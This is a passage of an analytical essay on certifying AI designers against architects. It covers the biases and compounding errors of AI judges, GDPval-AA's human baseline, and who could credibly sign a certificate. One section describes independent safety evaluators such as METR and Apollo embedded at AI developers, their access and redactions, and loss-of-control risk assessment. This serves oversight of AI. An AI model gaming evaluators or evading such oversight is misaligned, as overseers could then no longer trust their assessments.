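Accuracy, rather than bias, explains part of this pattern, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones. The effect also appeared between models from different companies, so a judge from another developer can still be biased if it resembles the model it grades.

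The evidence comes from models released in 2024 and questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be for floor plans. More recent evidence is mildly reassuring. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of legal work judged by a panel of models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The company checked whether each judge favoured its own family and found "minimal bias". But those judges apply detailed pass-or-fail criteria, which leave less room for taste than a choice between two library designs. That check would also miss a preference for similar models from other developers.

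### Mistakes that every judge makes

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This limits what a certifier can gain by adding AI judges to a panel.

Suppose that each AI judge wrongly prefers the worse of two libraries 25% of the time. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong about 16% of the time, and a majority of nine about 5%. Now suppose that each judge is still wrong 25% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because the worse library has a convincing render and a fault deep in its 3D model. Even if their other errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong about 21% of the time, and adding more judges cannot bring that below 20%.

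The judges would also agree unanimously on every pair that fooled them all, so a certifier could easily mistake these shared errors for reliability.

### Work that an AI has already selected

A developer can also use an AI judge to choose which outputs the certifier sees. In one of the GDPval experiments, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable, and a GPT-5 judge chose the best. Experts then graded the results, so any improvement they reported was visible to people. If a certifier had instead graded the results with a similar AI judge, the improvement would probably have looked larger than it was.

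To see why, suppose that an AI judge's score for a design is the sum of the design's real quality and an error caused by the judge's quirks, and that the two vary equally. On average, the highest-scoring of four designs scores about 1.46 units above the mean, where one unit is the standard deviation of real quality. Half of that, 0.73 units, is better quality, and the rest is error. A second AI judge with the same quirks would report the full 1.46, but an independent expert would see an improvement of only 0.73.

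The Remote Labor Index's judge may have had this problem. A critic agent added in 2026 had often approved the newer models' work before it reached the judge, another AI with a very similar job. The Center for AI Safety doesn't attribute the judge's leniency to this, but it could check by having the judge grade work that the same models produced without a critic.

### How many human verdicts an AI judge can replace

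A certifier can have people grade a random sample of the work, then use their verdicts to correct an AI judge's bias on the rest. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the bias can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, however many AI verdicts are available. If those labels are human verdicts, a trial that needed 200 of them without the AI judge would still need at least 100 with it.

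The result applies when each work either passes or fails, or wins or loses, and when the certifier wants an estimate that is right on average. In the standard method, the certifier averages the judge's verdicts over many works, then adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the works that both have graded. With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, a trial that would have needed $n$ human verdicts needs

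$$n(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half.

This formula roughly estimates what the two automated judges could save. The figures for GDPval assume that there are no ties, that each side wins half the time, and that one expert's verdict counts as the truth. The figure for the Remote Labor Index generously assumes that the judge found every project that people accepted.

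| Judge | Correlation with the human verdict | Human verdicts saved at most |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval's automated grader | 0.31 | 10% |
| A second GDPval expert | 0.42 | 17% |
| Remote Labor Index judge on GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 31% |
| Theoretical limit for a judge no more accurate than the model | 0.71 | 50% |

Even a second expert would save only 17%, which shows that much of the difficulty comes from disagreement among the experts. In experiments with test questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues seldom found savings above half, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit would not apply if an AI judged libraries better than it designs them, which might be the case, but a certifier would need human verdicts to establish that too.

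A judge that agrees with people on 90% of works can still overstate one model's pass rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10, if all its mistakes about each model go the same way. Without further assumptions, a certifier could trust the judge's ranking only for models more than 20 points apart.

In an extreme case, an AI judge can rank models from worst to best. Suppose it grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it grades correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model comes last. Real judges rarely fail so completely, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the answers for grading ten leading models on a general knowledge test, the ranking changed considerably, even though Llama was right 79% of the time. The Remote Labor Index judge's good ranking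 is therefore encouraging, but a certifier cannot take such a result for granted.

### GDPval-AA and its human baseline

GDPval-AA is the best-known attempt to run GDPval without human graders. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models the 220 public tasks, has an AI judge compare deliverables from two models at a time, and converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

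The first version used a single judge, a Google Gemini model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a second version with a rotating panel of judges and a scale that set human performance at 1,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818, Claude Opus 4.8 1,638 and GPT-5.5 1,531. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5 would beat a professional about 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 95%.

Those rates are hard to reconcile with other results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals, and that figure is already higher than it would be if ties counted as half a win. The two tests ran the model under different conditions, which may explain some of the difference. Elo also assumes that if model A usually beats model B, and model B usually beats professionals, then model A will beat professionals by the combined margin, which may not hold.

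In the announcement, Artificial Analysis did not explain how it had placed human work at 1,000 or report that people had checked the placement. It may have entered the professionals' deliverables in the comparisons, in which case the baseline is the AI judges' opinion of human work. It may instead have used OpenAI's expert verdicts to set the position of one or more models relative to people. That would be better, but AI judges would still have measured how far newer models were from that point.

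Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, objected to the first version in April. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA Benchmark Criticized* (2026) reported that he saw little value in having Gemini judge other models' answers to public questions. According to gentic.news, he thought the result "tells us nothing". Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reported that after the June update he repeated his objection to AI judges and public questions, and added that it was unclear how anyone had established the human rating.

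An AI judge can rank models usefully even when it misjudges their level, so "nothing" is too strong. Its ratings can give some help to a company that wants to know which model writes better reports. Mollick's complaint about the human rating is harder to answer, because a town that wants to know whether a model matches an architect needs to know where the architect's score came from.

Artificial Analysis has since dropped the human anchor and now fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. It also removed GDPval-AA from its main index, which now gives a large weight to AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with private tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added that test to the index in September, it said it was using more private tests partly to prevent gaming. Private tasks partly address the objection to public questions, but AI judges still do much of the grading.

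The panel for GDPval-AA consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis picks one of them to judge each comparison, which spreads each judge's biases across the results but doesn't correct individual verdicts. The judge receives documents as text and images, and only Gemini judges tasks with audio or video. The company also weights verdicts by each judge's estimated reliability, but it bases those estimates on past GDPval-AA verdicts. A judge that shared the panel's mistakes could look more reliable than one that caught them.

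The judges are now older than the top-ranked models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866 points. Claude Opus 5, one of the judges, was fifteenth with 1,730, and the other two judges were not in the top fifteen. By these ratings, Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5 in about 69% of comparisons. This is close to the situation Dorner and colleagues describe, in which the judge is worse at the task than the model it evaluates.

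However, the table does not look like simple favouritism. Meta and Moonshot took second and third place without a model on the panel, while OpenAI, which has a model on the panel, had none in the top fifteen. Anthropic had nine entries, but several were the same model with different settings, and its models also do well in tests with human graders.

### How errors compound from one judge to the next

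The Center for AI Safety calibrated its judge on four models that people had graded. A certifier could go back to people to calibrate each new judge, or save money by calibrating it on the previous judge's verdicts. Suppose people would accept 8% of the library designs from every generation of AI, but each generation's faults are hard enough to spot that its judge accepts 1.5 times as many designs as the standard it was calibrated to. Judges calibrated on people's verdicts would then accept 12% every time. If only the first judge were calibrated on people's verdicts, and each later one on its predecessor's, the first three judges would accept 12%, 18% and 27%.

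| Generation | People would accept | Judge calibrated on the previous judge | Judge calibrated on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 12% |
| 3 | 8% | 27% | 12% |

After three generations, the chain of judges inflates the pass rate by

$$1.5^3 = 3.375,$$

or about 3.4 times. The designs have not improved at all, but the certifier's records show the pass rate more than doubling between the first generation and the third. Each judge also agrees with the one before it on the works used for calibration, so a routine check would find nothing wrong.

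The judge on the Remote Labor Index inflated Opus 4.8's rate by much more than half. If every judge inflated the rate that much, 8.33% would become about 96% after three generations. Results like these would soon look implausible, but smaller errors could go unnoticed for longer. The errors could also partly cancel out if some judges were too strict.

A short version of this chain already exists. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own code, human experts scored 15 of the 54 items in one test, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that for most items they were therefore measuring agreement with a model rather than with people.

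Judges can also do worse as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models as judges, using three methods. Each judge had to pick the correct one of two answers to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. The older models that supplied answers solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead improved the results in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

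These drops are much smaller than the Remote Labor Index judge's errors, but the task was much simpler, because everything the judge needed was on the page. The study also found that most judges trained on newer answers judged older ones fairly well, so a certifier who updates a judge may still be able to use it to compare new models with their predecessors.

### The case for AI judges

Cost is the most obvious reason to use AI judges. OpenAI estimated that an expert's review costs $86, so the 1,980 comparisons for a single model on GDPval would cost about $170,000. New models appear every few weeks, and few certifiers could pay that much for each one.

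Expert panels are also hard to keep together. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested AI models on executives' decisions using a panel of experts, notes that a different panel would produce different numbers, and that adding new models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. An AI judge can grade a hundred models under the same instructions, as long as its developer keeps the same version running. But a consistent judge can still repeat the same error, and the Remote Labor Index judge applied one threshold throughout. *EuroExec* still concluded that human evaluation was the best method for open-ended tasks, and when it tried one leading model as a judge, the model showed the biases that earlier studies had reported.

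The case for AI judges is stronger when the aim is only to choose between models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), one of the studies that popularised AI judges, argues that changing the judge is likely to shift scores for single answers more than the results of comparisons. A developer deciding which of two versions to release can tolerate a judge that is too generous to both.

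The worry that human judges will eventually be unable to recognise superior work is serious in mathematics or code, where a result can be right even if hardly anyone can follow it. In architecture, it applies mainly to qualities that engineers can calculate or test, such as strength and energy use. An AI might, for example, design a library with a structure so efficient that no jury could tell it from a mistake, but engineers could check it. If residents, librarians and architects can't perceive an improvement in a building's character even after years of use, it is hard to see in what sense the character has improved. A claim that an AI matches experts also concerns work at about the experts' own level, which they should be able to judge if anyone can.

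### Human anchors for each generation

A human anchor is a set of human-scored works that a certifier uses to calibrate or check an AI judge. To stop errors from compounding, the certifier needs a new anchor for each generation of models, made up of the new model's own work.

Suppose an AI judge grades an AI's designs for 240 library briefs and accepts 18% of them. The certifier then has people grade a random 60 without showing them the judge's verdicts. The people accept five of the 60, while the judge had accepted those five and six others. The human sample alone gives a pass rate of 8.3%, with a margin of about 7 points either way. At best, combining it with the judge's verdicts narrows the margin to about 5.8 points, as if people had graded 86 designs. At the Remote Labor Index's pace, with three evaluators each spending 11.4 minutes on a project, grading the 60 designs would take the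 evaluators about 34 hours combined.

The anchor in this example removes most of the danger because it shows that the judge accepts more than twice as many designs as people do. But most of the work remains, because a certifier who wanted a margin of 3 points would still need several hundred human verdicts.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds the judge's rates of true and false acceptance into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. This could help if, for example, a judge was reliable on posters but not on 3D models. But the certifier has to supply those rates, and limits based on the four earlier models would have excluded the Remote Labor Index judge's actual error rate on GPT-5.5.

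Regular checks against people are practical for a company that runs many tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved some of its automated checks to a newer model, chosen because it agreed strongly with human judgement. Most models' scores on the company's main index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. This suggests replacing a judge need not disrupt a ranking, although an index that averages many tests can hide larger changes in one of them.

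### Several developers' judges, and checks that open the files

Using judges from several developers reduces the influence of any one judge's self-preference, but it would do less about the errors that Goel and colleagues found models increasingly share. A certifier can improve the panel by measuring how often candidate judges make the same mistakes on works that people have graded, then choosing judges whose mistakes differ from one another's and from those of the model under test. Publishing each judge's results separately would also help readers notice when a model wins only with its own developer's judge.

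Having judges inspect the files is the most direct response to what went wrong on the Remote Labor Index, but giving a judge access to a 3D program doesn't help much if it can't use the program well. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, covers judges that reach their verdicts through explicit checks rather than only reading what they are given. The Remote Labor Index judge was already an agent that opened deliverables in real applications, and it was still far too lenient.

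Ordinary software can do some of these checks more reliably. A short program can confirm that every file opens, that a room in the 3D model has the dimensions in the brief, and that the windows in the plan match those in the model. It can also render the 3D model from the same viewpoint as the submitted picture, for a person or an AI judge to compare. That comparison would probably have exposed the bathroom render. The software that scored the architecture exam relied on similar checks.

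Such checks catch only faults that someone thought to look for, and they don't assess a design's character. For the library, a certifier could use software to reject designs whose files contradict one another, then have AI judges compare the rest to find the strongest models. Architects could then grade a fresh sample of each model's work to decide whether it matches experts' work.

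## Which bodies could issue a credible certificate

Even a well-designed trial needs someone to organise it, choose the jurors and sign the result. Developers, clients, evaluators, professional bodies and governments could each do this, but each lacks something a town would want from a certifier. One contract provided for a panel of experts to rule on whether an AI had overtaken people at most kinds of work, but the two companies that signed it changed the terms six months later.

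### Five requirements

A certifier must be competent in design. An untrained judge could easily have accepted GPT-5.5's bathroom render without opening the 3D model. The certifier can hire architects, but it has to know enough about design to choose good ones, and enough about statistics to see that 20 briefs can't establish parity with experts.

The certifying body should also have no stake in the result. A stake can bias a trial even if everyone is honest, because reasonable people can disagree about how to count ties, how wide to make the margin or, as in *DesignTaste*, how much originality is worth. Someone who hoped the AI would win could choose the rules that favour it and sincerely believe in them. Fees paid by the applicant also create a stake. The public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, found that the body that certified the tower's cladding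 panels had failed to manage the conflict between keeping customers and being rigorous.

The certifier needs access to the exact model that clients will use, including its settings and any software around it. It also needs design briefs that the developer hasn't seen, because a developer that knows the briefs can train its model on them.

Freedom to publish matters because a developer that can suppress bad results can keep trying until it gets a good one. Suppose an AI's true win rate is 40%, just low enough that it should fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points. It has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one trial by luck. If its developer commissions ten trials, the chance that it passes at least one is

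$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%.$$

The evaluator who ran the lucky trial would have done nothing wrong, and clients would never hear of the other nine.

Finally, the certifier should be liable for its errors, because otherwise it could keep its fee even if its work was careless. Suppose it charges €50,000 for a certificate, and careless work has a one-in-ten chance of leaving a town with €1 million in repairs. If the certifier had to pay for those repairs, carelessness would cost it €100,000 on average, twice its fee.

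Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A certificate of parity is a claim about many designs, and libraries designed by professionals sometimes leak, so one leaking library doesn't prove the certificate wrong. The town would have to show that the certifier ran the trial badly or misreported it. Someone other than the certifier still has to be responsible for the building.

### Developers and the conditions they choose

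A developer knows its model better than anyone and can afford to hire architects. It can also publish unfavorable results, as OpenAI did when its own GDPval study ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first. But it has the largest stake of any possible certifier, and it usually chooses the test conditions.

The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much those conditions can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and a formula does the scoring, so jurors' tastes don't affect the scores. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the test's organiser, ARC Prize, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter. In the standard setup, the model relies on notes it chooses to carry forward. The adapter uses OpenAI's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record of a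 long game. The test also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

Each setup has a reasonable defence. Before Astra's results were published, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup made an earlier model work out each game afresh after every move. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and OpenAI's products already work that way. ARC Prize prefers a minimal setup that treats every developer's model alike, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. It now publishes and labels both kinds of score.

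However, labels can get lost. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gave the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people then compared this with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under the standard setup, and TNW admits that it did too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still impressive.

A certificate should also identify the people the AI was compared with. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity on this measure. That baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers had not selected for puzzle skill. Similarly, comparing an AI that designs libraries with random adults would not show that it matched architects.

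For a library, the AI should be tested under the conditions in which the town will use it. A test that erases the AI's memory will understate what the town gets if it is buying a service that remembers earlier meetings, and a test with the developer's best tools will overstate what it gets if it is buying access to the bare model. The certifier should choose the conditions before the trial and state them on the certificate.

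A developer could make its own declaration more credible by offering a warranty. If it promised to pay for defects in any library building its AI designed, it would lose money by overstating the AI's ability. The warranty would cover leaks and missing escape routes more easily than a dull reading room.

### Paid experts and the OpenAI–Microsoft panel

Architects are competent judges, and those who earn a fixed fee for each comparison have little reason to care whether the AI or the human expert wins. The firm that recruits them may care more, because it wants the developer's next contract. The firm also depends on the developer to supply the model's work, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the firm and its graders from publishing. The Remote Labor Index has a better arrangement than a purely private contract. Scale Labs runs the human evaluations and belongs to a company that sells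 services to AI developers, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-developed the index and also publishes the results.

Two companies with opposed interests might be more likely to appoint a fair panel than one company acting alone. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the versions of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. One version, which The Information reported in December 2024, used no expert judgement and counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its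 early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft under which an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would benefit from early verification, because it would end the revenue share OpenAI paid to Microsoft and could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before they expired in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service also lasted only until AGI.

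Microsoft therefore had good reasons to want a late verdict, but it also had some reasons to want an early one. It owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and would have gained if OpenAI's value rose after a declaration. The agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI declared AGI.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. Outsiders therefore could not assess the panel's competence or independence. OpenAI also controlled the timing, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

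In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, with the payments subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement contained nothing about AGI or the panel, and Willison inferred from the wording that the clause no longer applied.

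Both companies had billions of dollars at stake, and they eventually chose a date and a cap instead of an expert verdict. OpenAI said the change brought greater predictability, which is understandable, because nobody could predict what an undisclosed panel would decide by undisclosed criteria. The panel was also meant to settle a contract between two companies, so a town that relied on such a panel's verdict would have had no say in the criteria and no claim against the panel if the verdict was wrong.

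### Whether clients' choices are enough

A certificate may be unnecessary, because clients could choose AI designers the way they choose architects, by looking at past work and talking to the people who commissioned it. If clients who could afford professionals keep spending their own money on an AI, they evidently think it good enough. This evidence comes from real commissions, which include the conversation and revision that tests such as GDPval leave out. A certificate might even do harm, by favouring developers who can pay for a trial or by making one jury's taste the standard.

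For posters and web pages, a certificate would usually add little to what a company can find out for itself within a month or two. A company that orders a poster every week soon learns whether its supplier is any good, and it can replace a bad poster cheaply. It can also measure how many visitors to a web page manage to buy something.

A town may build one library in a generation. Suppose towns commission 200 AI-designed libraries a year, each takes two years to build, and a fault in the AI's roof detailing lets in water five years after opening. Towns will have commissioned about 1,400 libraries before the first roof leaks. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, so the bad reviews will concern a product it no longer sells.

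Rare faults are even harder for clients to notice. If 2% of the libraries an AI designs have a dangerous defect, compared with 0.5% of those architects design, 49 out of 50 towns that hire the AI will have no such defect to report. When a defect does appear, it often hurts readers and staff, who had no part in choosing the designer.

A certificate based on a jury's opinion of drawings could miss design defects. In 2013, the concave glass front of 20 Fenchurch Street, a London office tower nearing completion, focused sunlight onto the street and damaged a parked car. Professional architects had designed the tower, and the design had gone through the planning system. A panel comparing renderings would probably not have found the problem, but a calculation of where the sunlight would fall could have. Buildings therefore need technical checks before construction and inspections afterwards, whoever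 designs them.

Insurers could help with part of the certification. A company that insures thousands of buildings sees many more defects than any town does, and it can charge more to insure buildings designed by a model with a bad record. But it would be learning about old models, and it has no reason to care whether a library's children's area is a pleasant place to read.

### Independent evaluators

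Evaluators that neither sell AI nor compete with it can more easily meet the requirement of having no stake. The most developed examples assess AI safety rather than design quality, but the safety agreements described here are still a useful guide to the access a design evaluator could expect.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings.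 Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first big test of these terms came within a month. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much they had to take on trust, but they couldn't check METR's reasoning.

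OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months and had the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

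Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

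Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

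A design evaluator could manage with less access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is training the model or using it internally. A town will use only the finished model, so its certifier has little need to read the developer's messages. But the certifier needs to know which version it is testing, whether the briefs or similar ones were in the training data, and whether the developer has picked the best of several designs. It also needs to be told when any of this changes.

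Funding is a harder problem, because design trials need paid architects. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access to models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. At GDPval's average costs, 220 new briefs with two expert verdicts each would cost about $117,000, and full building designs would cost far more. If the developer paid the evaluator directly, the evaluator would have a financial stake in the result. That stake would be weaker if all developers paid into a fund and someone else assigned the evaluator.

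Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Without settled methods, evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their judgements. The same applies to design, where experts agree only moderately and a margin is partly a matter of opinion. Design evaluators can also publish more than safety evaluators can, because floor plans and jurors' marks seldom reveal how a developer trains its models.

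Existing safety evaluators would have to recruit the architects, and a small nonprofit couldn't pay to rebuild a library. An evaluator with design experts and insurance could meet all five requirements, as long as the developer kept granting access.

### What an architect's licence certifies

Professional associations such as the American Institute of Architects (AIA) and the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) have the expertise to write unseen briefs and could recruit large juries. But they also represent people who may lose work to AI, which gives them a stake in a negative verdict. An association could reduce this conflict of interest by running blind trials and letting outsiders set the margin, but a developer whose AI failed would still have grounds to complain.

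Licensing boards exist to protect the public. In the United States, a licence from a state board allows an architect to stamp drawings, so that the client and the building department know who is responsible for them. The board can suspend the licence of an incompetent or dishonest architect, and a client can sue a negligent one. British law reserves the title "architect" for people on a register but lets anyone design a building.

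An architect's licence certifies that the holder has reached a minimum standard and can be held to account, not that their libraries are as good as those of other architects. An AI might pass the examination, but it has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. If a board banned one model, the developer could release a nearly identical one under another name. A model could also repeat a mistake in thousands of buildings at once, while an architect's habitual mistake affects only the dozens built in one career.

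AI can already contribute to buildings under an architect's licence, because the architect remains responsible for the drawings. US boards generally forbid architects to stamp work that they neither prepared nor supervised. An architect's liability may be more useful to a town than a certificate that the AI matches experts, because the town can sue the architect over a faulty design. This arrangement works only if the architect checks the design, and an architect who receives a complete set of drawings from an AI in an hour will be tempted to skim them. Boards could test how well architects check AI drawings by planting faults in them and counting how many the supervising architects catch.

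### Standards for people and for products

International standards already cover bodies that certify people and bodies that certify products. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, is a poor fit for AI because it assumes the candidate is a person and relies on examinations as evidence of broader competence. An architect who can design a stair and a site plan can usually also read a brief and notice a missing door. The Remote Labor Index showed that AI's abilities are less even, so passing an examination meant for people is weaker evidence of what an AI can do outside it.

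ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, processes and services, fits better and covers much of what a town would want. A certification body under this standard can't design or manufacture the products it certifies, and it must have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. It must also keep each product under surveillance for as long as the supplier uses the certification mark.

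However, the standard doesn't supply the test. Someone would still have to write the requirements, including the kinds of building, the choice of jurors, the margin and the permitted rate of dangerous faults. A body could follow every rule about impartiality and still apply a test that any AI would pass. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, doesn't supply a suitable test either, because it covers how an organisation runs its AI systems and not how good their designs are.

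Certifying a service would make more sense than certifying a model. The certificate could cover a named version of the AI, its software, the technical checks on its drawings and a licensed architect who reviews and stamps them. That is closer to what a town would buy, and the town would have someone to hold responsible. The certificate would show that the whole service matches architects, which is weaker evidence that the AI alone does.

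### What governments could add

Unlike any private certifier, a government can compel developers to grant access, require them to register every trial before it starts, and decide by law who pays when a certified design fails. It can also apply pressure without a law. Anthropic presented its arrangement with METR partly in the context of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

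Governments are less suited to giving the verdict themselves. Many want their country's AI companies to succeed, and as buyers of schools and libraries they want cheaper design. The law often protects them from being sued over regulatory decisions. A government that wrote "as good as an architect" into its building rules would also repeat San Mateo's mistake of giving legal force to a standard that two reasonable officials could apply differently.

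The most credible arrangement would split the work. A government would guarantee access and the right to publish, an independent evaluator would run the trial and sign the certificate, and professional associations would nominate jurors without controlling the result. Clients would help set the margin, and the evaluator would carry insurance. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense for public buildings but not for posters. A town offered a simpler certificate can use the table below to see what the signatory is likely to lack.

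| Who signs | Competence in design | No stake in the result | Access to the model and unseen tasks | Freedom to publish | Liability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can hire it | No | Full access to the model, but may know the tasks | Yes, and can also hide failures | Only if it offers a warranty |
| Paid graders and recruiting firms | Strong | Partial: firms want repeat work | Whatever the developer supplies | Depends on the contract | Usually little |
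| Clients | Strong on use, weaker on technical faults | Mixed: they want good work at a low price | The version on sale, with their own new briefs | Yes | They bear many of the losses themselves |
| Independent evaluators | Would have to recruit architects | Yes, if developers don't fund them directly | By agreement with the developer | Yes, subject to redactions and sometimes delays | Little without insurance |
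| Professional associations | Strong | No: members compete with AI | The version on sale, with briefs they write | Yes | Possible with insurance |
| Licensing boards | Strong on minimum standards | Partial: architects often sit on them | Would need an agreement or a new law | Yes | Often protected by law |
| Governments | Can hire it | Mixed: industrial policy and cheaper buildings | Can compel it by law | Yes, though they may choose secrecy | Often protected by law |
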